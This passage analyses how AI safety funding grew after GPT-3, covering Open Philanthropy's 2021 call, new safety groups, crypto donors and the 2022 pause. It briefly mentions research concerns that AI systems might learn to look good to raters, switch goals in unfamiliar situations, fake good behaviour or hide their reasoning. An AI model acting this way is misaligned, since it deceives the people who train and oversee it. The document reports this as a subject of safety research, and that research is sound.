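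The call focused on scenarios in which developers build advanced AI systems out of large neural networks and train them with human ratings. Beckstead and Bergal worried that raters might be unable to judge complicated behaviour, so a system could learn to look good instead of doing well. A system might also behave well throughout training and then pursue a different goal in an unfamiliar situation.

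The published deadline was 10 January 2022, later than the 1 December 2021 in the draft but still before Chinchilla and PaLM. Open Philanthropy also offered to pay for access to OpenAI's larger models, which OpenAI had recently begun letting outsiders fine-tune for a fee. Before then, a university group could do little more with GPT-3 than write prompts, and it could not spend $5 million training its own. These limits help explain why research money could be so slow to follow GPT-3.

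The awards came in April 2022 and totalled $14,459,002. Open Philanthropy's *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022) names 24 recipients, 20 of them at universities or research institutes. The average award was about $600,000 if the list is complete. Fourteen recipients were working on human feedback or truthfulness, the two research directions where the call specifically suggested using large language models. A later version of the list, Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022), adds four academics and omits the four people without an institution.

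Much of this new supply therefore came from established professors rather than new organisations. Some probably changed direction because of the call, while others may have found a new funder for work they would have done anyway. One recipient, David Bau of Northeastern University, later received another $562,128 to study how large language models work.

### What technical grants had paid for before

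Before 2020, Open Philanthropy's funding for technical work went mainly to whole institutions (OpenAI, CHAI and MIRI) and to doctoral fellowships. Institutions with general support choose their own research topics, so these awards can't be compared by topic with the 2022 awards. But MIRI was known for theory, and the 2021 call was only for projects that used deep learning.

If GPT-3 drew money towards language models, older theoretical work should have received less. MIRI's two-year award of February 2020 was due for renewal in early 2022, and no award of similar size followed that year. That is consistent with such a shift, but there are other explanations. MIRI had received large cryptocurrency gifts in 2021, so it needed Open Philanthropy less. It had also more or less given up on its main line of technical research, Buck Shlegeris recalls in *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, a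 conversation with his colleague Ryan Greenblatt. Shlegeris had worked on that research before co-founding Redwood.

Several of the themes were also older than GPT-3. When Anthropic (2021) announced its first funding round, it listed *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and learning from human preferences among its team's past research, and both date from 2016 or 2017. GPT-3 gave researchers a much more capable system to try these ideas on. Work unrelated to language models also continued. Around 2021, Open Philanthropy gave the University of Washington $730,000 to study adversarial robustness, or keeping AI systems reliable when someone is trying to fool them.

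The change had gone much further by 2025, when Open Philanthropy planned to spend roughly $40 million on 21 areas of technical research. These included whether language models fake good behaviour and whether they hide reasoning in their written working. Researchers could not have usefully studied either question on GPT-2.

### Six new groups

| Group | Started | Early work | Early money |
|---|---|---|---|
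| Anthropic | Beginning of 2021 | Building and studying large models | $704 million from investors |
| Alignment Research Center (ARC) | April 2021 | Theory | About $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy |
| Redwood Research | Mid-2021 | Experiments on language models | $20.1 million from Open Philanthropy |
| FAR AI | First grant October 2021, public launch mid-2022 | Engineers for other researchers' projects | About $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy |
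| Conjecture | April 2022 | Language models and theory | Venture capital |
| Center for AI Safety | 2022 | Research, training and advocacy | $5.2 million from Open Philanthropy |

The Open Philanthropy figures run to the end of 2022.

Anthropic's founders connected their decision with GPT-3 most directly. Dario Amodei left OpenAI in December 2020, and 14 colleagues eventually followed. In an account quoted by Contrary Research, which profiles companies, he says that "in the wake of making GPT-2 and GPT-3" a group at OpenAI came to believe that models would keep improving with more compute, almost without limit, and that scaling would not give them the right values, so somebody also had to work on safety.

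But these people already knew about scaling before GPT-3. Amodei had co-written the scaling-laws paper four months before the model came out. *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate accelerationists*, a critical essay, describes him as co-leading the team that built both models, and names Jared Kaplan, Tom Brown and Benjamin Mann among the small group that made their release possible. They helped to build GPT-3 because they already expected scaling to work. GPT-3's success probably mattered more to their investors, and Anthropic lists the model first among the team's previous research.

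Conjecture, launched in 2022, was even more explicit about timelines. Its founders wrote in the launch announcement, "We default to short timelines," and said they generally accepted the scaling hypothesis. Most of the founders and early staff came from EleutherAI, which Pablo, writing on the EA Forum, describes as a volunteer collective that builds and releases large language models. The founders chose to form a company because they thought it could raise money quickly while leaving them free to do alignment research. Their backers included Bankman-Fried, the payments entrepreneurs Patrick and John Collison and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. The founders' timelines shaped Conjecture, but a count of safety grants would omit its funding because it was venture capital.

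Paul Christiano, by contrast, left OpenAI to return to theory, and announced the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in April 2021. Answering readers' questions in *AMA* a few days later, he said he had always expected to go back to theoretical work and would probably have left sooner if a colleague's departure had not put him in charge of OpenAI's alignment team. He also had less reason to stay because so many of the people he talked to had left. The departures that led to Anthropic therefore affected when ARC began, but not its purpose. ARC wrote in *ARC is hiring!* that it had two researchers in early 2022 and was looking for methods that would work however far developers scaled up machine learning.

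At Redwood, Shlegeris and several others dropped an earlier project in mid-2021 and decided to do experimental safety research. They first tried to stop a language model from ever describing an injury when it continued a piece of fan fiction. This required a model that could write passable stories, but not necessarily one as large as GPT-3. Shlegeris remembers the field as so small that there were easy, useful projects nobody had taken up. He doesn't mention GPT-3 or a change in timelines when he explains the decision.

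FAR AI, originally called the Fund for Alignment Research, was started to address two practical problems. Its founders wrote in their launch post that many academics and independent researchers wanted more collaborators but had no easy way to hire them, and that talented people who wanted to work on AI safety could not find a way in. These problems had little to do with GPT-3, but the model may have influenced the choice of projects. FAR AI had started a competition to find tasks on which language models perform worse as they get larger, and its engineers also planned to look for weaknesses in a Go-playing program.

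Dan Hendrycks started the Center for AI Safety with Oliver Zhang after finishing his doctorate, which partly explains its timing. In September 2021 he and three co-authors had published a research plan, which the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Research* summarises. The plan covers withstanding attacks and unusual conditions, detecting hazards, steering AI systems and reducing dangers in how people use them. It is about machine learning in general and does not depend on GPT-3.

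GPT-3 was clearly connected to some of these groups' experiments, but only Anthropic's founders mentioned it when explaining why they started. The others may not have thought it worth mentioning, since by 2021 everyone in the field knew about it.

### Anthropic's money was investment

Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million in May 2021. The other investors included Dustin Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. Bankman-Fried led the second round, which raised $580 million in 2022. Tallinn invested again, and two of Bankman-Fried's colleagues, Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh, also took part.

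Unlike donors, these investors received shares. Their money also paid for more than safety research, because Amodei's stated aim was to build "more capable, general, and reliable AI systems". The investors might otherwise have bought shares in another company, so their money would not necessarily have gone to charities.

Counting it makes an enormous difference to any total:

| What the total includes | 2021, $ million | 2022, $ million | Change |
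|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy's AI awards | At least 69.7 | About 72 | +3% |
| The same, plus 10% of Anthropic's rounds | 82 | 130 | +58% |
| The same, plus all of Anthropic's rounds | 194 | 652 | +237% |

The 10% share is invented, to show that even a small fraction would noticeably change the funding total. Together, the two rounds are more than 60% larger than the total of about $431 million that the four main grantmakers gave to AI safety from 2015 to 2023. Including them could make 2022 the year safety funding more than tripled, although Open Philanthropy's own funding hardly grew.

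*An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* provides a better guide by estimating what companies spend on safety staff. This estimate leaves out most computing costs, but it measures safety work as it happens. Adding the investment rounds to it would count some of the money twice.

The rounds show how expensive this kind of research had become. Anthropic had around 40 employees when it raised the $580 million, or about $14.5 million per employee, and it planned to spend the money on large-scale experimental infrastructure. ARC's two theorists needed little besides salaries. If GPT-3 persuaded researchers to work on large models, it could have increased how much they could spend without increasing their number.

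### Funders helped create their own grantees

Redwood Research, one of the new groups, had ties to Open Philanthropy before receiving its first award from the funder. By October 2021, a month before the date of that award, Karnofsky and Christiano were two of the three people on Redwood's board. Christiano was also an adviser to Cotra on her forecasting report. Beckstead investigated the award while he was also working on the call for proposals.

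FAR AI received its first grant about nine months before its public launch. Longterm Wiki also lists the recipient as the Language Model Safety Fund. In July 2022 FAR AI was still a project of another charity, according to the Fund for Alignment Research's job advertisement *Operations Manager* (2022). Its co-founder Adam Gleave had held an Open Philanthropy fellowship during his doctorate (Foresight Institute, *Mentor Adam Gleave*), as had Hendrycks (SCAI, *Dr Dan Hendrycks*). The fellowship programme was running by 2018, so some of what funders could support in 2022 came from plans that Open Philanthropy had made well before GPT-3.

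Grantees then trained other people whom funders could support. In December 2021, Redwood brought about 40 people to Berkeley for a three-week machine learning course. Shlegeris thinks perhaps most of them now work on AI safety, though he accepts that many would have done so without the course.

Counting new groups can also overstate the growth in research. Redwood and Anthropic were competing for some of the same people, and an engineer who chose Redwood over Anthropic gave Open Philanthropy another salary to pay without adding a researcher to the field. Shlegeris regrets that this competition led Redwood to present itself as more successful than it was.

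### More projects or more urgency

By the end of 2022, Open Philanthropy had awarded about $28 million to Redwood, the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and ARC, with over two-thirds going to Redwood. The awards from the 2021 call, which later totaled $16.6 million, bring the sum to about $45 million, just under a third of Open Philanthropy's recorded AI awards for 2021 and 2022. ARC had received only just over $260,000 by July 2022, according to the EA Forum's *Alignment Research Center*, before an award of $1.25 million that November.

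These sums are an upper limit on how much new groups and projects can explain, because a funder in a hurry would have supported many of the same people. Separating the effect of new applicants from the effect of hurry would require information about the projects that were not funded. Suppose a foundation funds 20 of 100 applications one year and 30 of 150 the next. It accepted one in five both times, so the extra spending probably comes from the extra applications. If it had instead funded 30 of 100 in the second year, either the applications had improved or its standards had fallen.

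Reviewers could test whether the foundation had lowered its standards by scoring a mixture of old and new applications with the dates removed. If the additional projects were no better than ones the foundation had rejected a year earlier, its standards had fallen, which could be because it felt more urgency or because it had more money. If the additional projects were clearly better, their quality could explain the grants without any change in the foundation's timelines.

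Grant length is another clue to funders' timelines, though a weak one. Open Philanthropy gave Redwood its $10.7 million renewal for 18 months and limited projects under the 2021 call to two years, whereas CHAI received five-year grants in 2016 and 2021. A funder might prefer short projects because it expects AI soon, or because it is unsure about a new grantee.

Beckstead's long timelines are more informative, because he investigated Redwood's first award and co-wrote the call. In a March 2021 essay, Cotra argued that language models had become good enough for useful safety experiments, which was a reason for both the award and the call that did not depend on expecting AGI soon. But Open Philanthropy went looking for people to do those experiments, so it was partly responsible for the number of fundable projects.

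The shortage of grantmakers also affects how much difference new groups could make. Funding twenty-four projects takes a lot of staff time, while one award of about $10 million to people the staff already know probably takes less time per dollar. Redwood may therefore have let Open Philanthropy spend money it had wanted to spend for years, without anyone at Open Philanthropy becoming more worried about AI.

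## New donors and the source of their money

The price of ether, the cryptocurrency of the Ethereum network, rose from a low of roughly $110 in 2020 to about $4,170 in May 2021. Several AI safety donors kept much of their wealth in ether or other cryptocurrencies, so they could have given far more in 2021 than in 2020 even if OpenAI had never built GPT-3.

### Tallinn's pledge

In 2020 Jaan Tallinn, the main donor to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, publicly promised that every year for five years he would give at least 20,000 times the lowest price ether reached that year. He counts what he calls endpoint grants, which go to the organisations that do the work, so money he gives to other grantmakers doesn't strictly count until they pass it on.

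The lowest price in 2021 was $718.11, so the minimum was 20,000 times that, or $14.4 million. Tallinn gave $22 million, $7.6 million more than he had promised. *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* (Tallinn, 2025) reports $51 million in grants for 2024, the last year of the pledge, against a minimum of $42 million.

| Year | Lowest ether price | Minimum, $ million | Given, $ million | Excess, $ million |
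|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | About $110 | About 2.2 | 4.3 | About 2.1 |
| 2021 | $718.11 | 14.4 | 22 | 7.6 |
| 2022 | $993.64 | 19.9 | 23 | 3.1 |
| 2023 | $1,190.03 | 23.8 | 44 | 20.2 |
| 2024 | $2,100.00 | 42.0 | 51 | 9.0 |

The 2020 minimum is an estimate. Tallinn, in *Jaan Tallinn's 2020 Philanthropy Overview*, wrote only that he had beaten it "by about 2x".

Tallinn would have owed the $14.4 million for 2021 whatever he believed about AI, so shorter timelines could have increased only what he gave beyond that. They could still have affected who received the $14.4 million, because the formula fixes only the amount. His giving rose by $17.7 million between 2020 and 2021, and the formula accounts for about $12 million of that. Over the whole five years, it accounts for about 85% of the rise.

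The amount Tallinn gave above his minimum did not closely follow the forecasts. It fell by more than half in 2022, when Cotra, Lifland and the Metaculus crowd all moved their dates earlier. In *Jaan Tallinn's 2022 Philanthropy Overview*, he reported giving $23 million that year, only $1 million more than in 2021. Ether had lost over three-quarters of its May 2021 value by its lowest point in 2022, so he had less to spare. His minimum still rose, because ether's lowest price in 2021 had been even lower.

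The best evidence for a change of mind is the $20.2 million excess in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT. In the discussion under *Jaan Tallinn's 2023 Philanthropy Overview*, Tallinn wrote that the top priority should be to "(quickly!) slow down the extinction race". But the collapse of FTX had also left many projects looking for a new donor that year. Tallinn had also mentioned, when reporting his 2021 grants, a substantial charitable project that was not in the figures and that he might count in a later year.

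Tallinn explained that he was likely to need it if ether held its price, because he would then owe more than the Survival and Flourishing Fund's usual process could handle. At the May 2021 price, the yearly minimum would have been $83 million. A shortage of grantmaking capacity could therefore limit his giving, as it did Open Philanthropy's.

Tallinn's yearly reports date the pledge only to 2020, so he may have made it before GPT-3 came out on 28 May. If he made it afterwards, GPT-3 may have persuaded him to, but the pledge was worth only about $2 million a year at ether's lowest price in 2020. Its value grew almost twentyfold by 2024 because the price of ether rose by that much.

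Tallinn's interest in AI risk was much older. Kahn (2020), in *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity*, traces it to his early investment in DeepMind, made with money from Skype, the internet telephone company he co-founded. He later helped found two research institutes concerned with threats to humanity, and gave to MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute. Tallinn told Kahn that he kept most of his personal wealth in cryptocurrency and donated it directly, because selling it first would have meant paying capital gains tax. When the price rises, such a donor gains both in the value of his holdings and in the tax he avoids by donating them.

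In 2025 a reader asked Tallinn whether his timelines had led him to plan how to give away the rest of his money. He answered that he had no plan and that "my timelines are quite uncertain". He added that even if he knew money would stop mattering in two years, it would not be obvious what to spend it on. Although the five-year promise was over, he had already pledged at least $10 million for the Survival and Flourishing Fund's next round.

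### The cryptocurrency gifts of 2021

In *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021), MIRI announced two large gifts it had received that spring. An anonymous investor gave tokens that MIRI sold for $15.6 million. Buterin, the inventor of Ethereum, surprised MIRI with a gift of 1,050 ether worth $4.4 million.

Both donors had given before. The anonymous investor gave MIRI $1.01 million in ether in 2017, and Buterin had given more than $1 million before 2021, much of it in the 2017 fundraiser. Cryptocurrency did well in both 2017 and 2021. Ether was worth about $1,240 when Tallinn gave 350 of it to a British AI company in January 2018, but the price then fell by about 90% before its low in 2020. These donors therefore made their big gifts when their holdings were worth a lot, and they made the first of them more than two years before GPT-3.

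The terms of the anonymous gift don't suggest that the donor expected transformative AI within a few years. MIRI could spend at most $2.5 million of it a year from 2021 to 2024, and had to wait until 2025 for the remaining $5.6 million, over a third of the total. A donor with such short timelines would have had little reason to hold money back for so long, though they might have done so to stop a small organisation from growing too fast. In 2021 MIRI could spend only about $6.9 million of the $20 million it had received from the two donors.

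Buterin gave away far more that year to other causes. Part of his wealth came from Shiba Inu, a joke cryptocurrency that had made him much richer on paper for reasons unrelated to AI. In August 2020 its pseudonymous founder claimed to have given Buterin half of all the coins, and promised that the currency would survive as long as Buterin didn't sell them, according to Fortune (2021). Nine months later all the coins together had a market value of about $11 billion.

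The EA Forum discussion *Vitalik Buterin just donated $54M in ETH to GiveWell* mentions most of the gifts Buterin made in May 2021. The table adds his gift to the Future of Life Institute, one of the two institutes Tallinn helped found.

| Recipient | Cause | Value when given, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| India Crypto-Covid Relief Fund | Covid-19 relief | About 1,000 |
| Future of Life Institute | AI and other large risks | 665 |
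| Methuselah Foundation | Slowing ageing | 330 |
| GiveWell | Health in poor countries | 54 |
| MIRI | AI safety | 4.4 |
| Charter Cities Institute | New cities | About 2 |

Excluding the gift to the Future of Life Institute, AI safety received 0.3% of the money. Including it raises the share to about a third, if all of the institute's work counts as AI safety. Either way, most of the money went elsewhere, and causes as different as ageing and malaria gained at the same time, as the wealth explanation predicts.

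These values are also very uncertain, since nobody could have sold so many coins at the market price. The gift to India alone was about a tenth of all the Shiba Inu coins available, and the price fell by 33% when the news came out, leaving that gift worth about $760 million. The size of the Future of Life Institute's gift suggests that it came from the same windfall. If so, the institute would have had to sell carefully to raise anything like $665 million.

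Buterin attached no conditions to the gift, and part of it serves as an endowment, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Finances*. The institute did little fundraising in 2025 and relied on these savings to cover most of the $46 million it spent, including nearly $27 million in grants to other charities. At that rate, $665 million would last about 14 years. The 2021 cryptocurrency boom therefore paid for much of the institute's work in 2025, though someone looking only at the grants might have attributed them to the release of ChatGPT.

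### The Future Fund

The Future Fund was the only large AI safety donor of the period founded after GPT-3. Its money came from FTX, whose business depended on cryptocurrency trading. Whatever its founders believed about AI, they could hardly have opened such a fund in early 2020, because FTX had not yet made Bankman-Fried rich.

*An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* estimates that the fund, which opened in February 2022, had given about $20 million for AI safety by June and about $32 million by August. Open Philanthropy, the field's largest funder, awarded about $48 million for AI from January to July, so the fund was giving roughly two-thirds as much within its first half-year.

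Some of the projects depended on recent AI. The largest grant the survey lists is $5 million to Ought, which was building Elicit, a research assistant based on language models. But Lionel Levine, a mathematician at Cornell, received $1.5 million for theoretical work on alignment. AI Impacts received $250,000 for its survey of machine-learning researchers, so cryptocurrency money helped produce some of the forecasts that other funders read.

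The simplest explanation for how the fund could spend so much so soon is that Bankman-Fried had become very rich and wanted to give the money away quickly. Language models may have influenced which projects the fund chose, but they don't explain the scale or speed of its spending. Its staff's timelines don't either, since Beckstead put the chance of AGI by 2043 at only 20% when he announced the fund's prizes.

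In November 2022 the fund stopped making grants because FTX had failed, although forecasters had been shortening their AI timelines all year. Many grantees also had to return money they had received since 11 August, three months before FTX filed for bankruptcy, so the fund's reliable giving lasted less than six months.

### Spending on other causes

Open Philanthropy's spending is harder to interpret, because it had supported AI safety since 2015 and had many other reasons to grow. But it also funded several other causes, so one can check whether AI safety funding grew at their expense or alongside them.

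Open Philanthropy recommended over $200 million in grants in 2020 and expected to recommend over $200 million again in 2021, according to Karnofsky's *Our Progress in 2020 and Plans for 2021*. It ended up recommending over $400 million in 2021, according to *Our Progress in 2021 and Plans for 2022* (Karnofsky and Berger, 2022). Support for charities recommended by GiveWell, which looks for the most cost-effective ways to help people in poor countries, rose from $100 million to $300 million.

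Spending on GiveWell's charities grew by about the same amount as total spending. Both totals are rounded down, so spending on everything else, including AI, could still have grown by tens of millions of dollars. The money for GiveWell included $27 million for mosquito nets in two Nigerian states, which could not have been prompted by a forecast about AI.

Whether AI's share rose or fell depends on how one counts multi-year awards. The table divides Open Philanthropy's larger AI awards by its total recommendations:

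| How AI awards are counted | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| By award date | 5% | 17% | 11% |
| The same, with MIT's award in 2021 | 5% | 21% | 9% |
| Spread over the years they cover | 11% | 8% | – |

By award date, AI's share more than tripled in 2021 and then fell by about a third. Both the rise and the fall are larger if MIT's $13.3 million award is counted in 2021. The grants database dates it to March 2022, but Karnofsky and Berger list a major grant to MIT for the same kind of research among their recommendations for 2021, so they had probably made the decision by then. If the AI awards are instead spread over the years they were meant to cover, AI's share fell in 2021. This estimate is rougher because the grants to other causes are not spread out in the same way.

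Comparing longer periods reduces the problem. Open Philanthropy's AI awards roughly doubled, from about $67 million in larger awards in 2019 and 2020 to about $142 million in 2021 and 2022. Its giving to all causes rose at least as fast. Berger says in *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* that it recommended over $650 million in 2022, by far its highest total up to then. Adding its 2021 giving brings the total for the two years to over $1,050 million. Rough estimates of its total giving in 2019 run from $175 million to $260 million, which puts the total for 2019 and 2020 at $375 million to $460 million. On these figures, AI's share fell from 15–18% in 2019 and 2020, before GPT-3 or soon after it, to about 13% in 2021 and 2022. Smaller awards missing from the earlier AI totals could change these shares by a few points, but it is hard to find any large move towards AI.

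This is good evidence against the idea that GPT-3 or shorter timelines caused most of the growth in Open Philanthropy's AI spending. But the shortage of grantmakers that Cotra described could have kept AI's share flat even if Open Philanthropy wanted to raise it. Open Philanthropy could give GiveWell's charities another $200 million without hiring many people because GiveWell's researchers had already found and checked those charities, but nobody did the same job for AI safety.

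Open Philanthropy was looking for ways to give faster across many causes, of which AI was only one. In 2022 it set aside $150 million for the best programmes at other foundations, which would choose the final recipients. It planned to hire more than 30 people that year and over 100 within four years. It also aimed to double its 2021 recommendations in 2022 and triple them by 2025.

A foundation can raise all its budgets together for reasons other than greater wealth. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna expected to give away nearly everything in their lifetimes, so they would have had to increase their giving at some point even if their shares had never risen in value. The comparison across causes is therefore about as consistent with their earlier plan as with a rise in their wealth.

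### The November 2022 pause

In November 2022, after FTX failed and shares in Meta, Facebook's owner, fell, Open Philanthropy paused most new "longtermist" grants, its term for work meant to protect the far future. These grants covered AI, biosecurity and the growth of the effective altruism community. Open Philanthropy paused them even though Cotra, one of its researchers, had brought her median AI forecast forward to 2040 three months earlier. It kept existing commitments and still made some urgent grants.

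In *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*, Karnofsky (2023) repeated his reasons for the pause. With the FTX Foundation gone, Open Philanthropy expected many more applications than it could fund. It also had less money, particularly because Meta's shares had fallen, and the number of people doing this kind of work was growing. He did not mention timelines. OpenAI released ChatGPT while the pause was in force.

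Open Philanthropy did not pause its health grants in the same way. A fall in its donors' wealth would have been a reason to cut grants to every cause, so the loss of FTX was probably the main trigger for the pause. That was still a financial reason, but it concerned Bankman-Fried's fortune, and Open Philanthropy had none of its own money in FTX.

During the pause, Karnofsky and his colleagues ranked nearly all the longtermist grants they had made in the previous 18 months, along with some made by FTX's funders. They then asked how far down the list they could afford to fund. By value, about 40% of Open Philanthropy's grants would have passed the new standard outright, and another 30% would have passed under some conditions, for example if they took little time to investigate. Karnofsky's best single estimate of the share that would have passed was 55%.

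Open Philanthropy had therefore raised its standards just as its researchers' timelines were getting shorter. A funder acting mainly out of urgency should have lowered them. Some readers told Karnofsky to spend more, arguing that there were as many good projects as before but fewer donors to pay for them, so each dollar would achieve more. That argument is also about the supply of money, and it applies equally well if timelines are long.

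Karnofsky also explained how he had set the budget. He worked out how much Open Philanthropy could spend each year if it wanted its longtermist money to last for 20 to 50 years. For money that earns a return of r a year after inflation and has to last n years, the formula is:

yearly spending = capital × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

With a 5% return, using up the capital in equal annual amounts means spending about 8% of the initial sum each year over 20 years, or about 5.5% over 50 years. Karnofsky did not consider the difference huge. His new guidelines left room for spending to double before it reached the 20-year rate, which means it started at about 4%, a rate at which the money would never run out.

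The same formula shows roughly how much a revised forecast should change a foundation's spending. Suppose a foundation wants to spend everything by the median date for transformative AI. In late 2022, a median of 2050 would have given it 28 years and a yearly budget of 6.7% of its capital, while a median of 2040 would have given it 18 years and a budget of 8.6%. Cotra's revision would therefore have raised its spending by about 27%. A fall of just over a fifth in the value of its investments would have cancelled the increase, and shares and cryptocurrencies often move that much in a few months.

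The formula covers only the pace of spending. Shorter timelines can also be a reason to choose AI over other causes, and Karnofsky's plans left room for a change there. Longtermist work had received about 30% of Open Philanthropy's money up to the end of 2022. In his planning, he assumed it would end up with 30–50%, and he thought the share might go higher. He did not connect this with forecasts, but one would expect it from an organisation that was becoming more worried about AI.

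Karnofsky expected longtermist funding to stay flat or rise despite the higher standards, because so many good projects had lost their funding. If spending depended only on wealth, he should have expected it to fall. AI awards did fall in 2023, though multi-year grants and the staff shortage may explain that. The pause is therefore strong evidence that finances could outweigh shorter timelines in funding decisions for a few months, but weaker evidence about what determined spending over several years.

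### Why these donors chose AI safety

Any explanation of why these donors gave to AI safety has to include what they already believed and whom they knew. Rising wealth is not enough to explain it, because most people who made money from cryptocurrency in 2021 didn't give to AI safety.

Tallinn had worried about AI since he invested in DeepMind. The two cryptocurrency donors to MIRI had supported it since 2017, and Beckstead had worked on AI grants at Open Philanthropy before he ran the Future Fund. All of them were interested in AI safety before the extra money arrived, which answers the objection. But they were also interested before GPT-3 came out in May 2020, so this answer doesn't give GPT-3 much of a role.

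Personal contacts also mattered. Tallinn wrote in 2025 that when he became interested in AI safety, almost everyone who knew anything about it lived around San Francisco or in Oxford, so he found his collaborators there and kept funding people in the same places. Some effective altruists thought they had helped to steer Buterin's gifts. *How Effective Altruists Influenced Vitalik Buterin to Donate* quotes one of them, Greg Colbourn, as writing, "I'm not sure if we can claim credit ..." After the gifts, charities in the movement set up shared digital wallets to handle large cryptocurrency donations safely.

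GPT-3 could still have influenced people who were already interested in AI safety. Buterin's gifts to MIRI and the Future of Life Institute in 2021 were far larger than anything he had given MIRI before, and he may have thought AI was more urgent than he had in 2017. But he also gave enormous sums for Covid-19 relief and research on ageing, so a change in his views on AI isn't needed to explain the size of his AI safety gifts.

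If impressive AI systems turned wealthy people into AI safety donors, many more should have appeared after ChatGPT than after GPT-3. A 2026 survey of the field's funders found surprisingly few new donors. Giving was rising sharply, however, including at funders that predated ChatGPT. Open Philanthropy, by then called Coefficient Giving, was more than doubling its AI safety grants from the year before. Macroscopic, a Swiss foundation founded in 2019, was more than tripling its own and planned to give up to $100 million. Longview Philanthropy, which has advised rich donors since 2018, had directed about $177 million to reducing AI risk by June, roughly three times its total for 2025.

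Nearly all the large funders had been in the field for years. Even Lightcone Commons, a new fund, was starting with money from Tallinn, Moskovitz and the Long-Term Future Fund. The main exception was the OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI and planned to give away $1 billion across all its causes in 2026. Its wealth came from the same progress in AI that had made people worried, so its grants can't help distinguish between the two explanations.

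The survey may have missed some new donors, because someone who became interested in AI last year can give through an adviser that has existed since 2018. But if ChatGPT brought in so few large donors under their own names in four years, GPT-3, which far fewer people had used, probably brought in even fewer.
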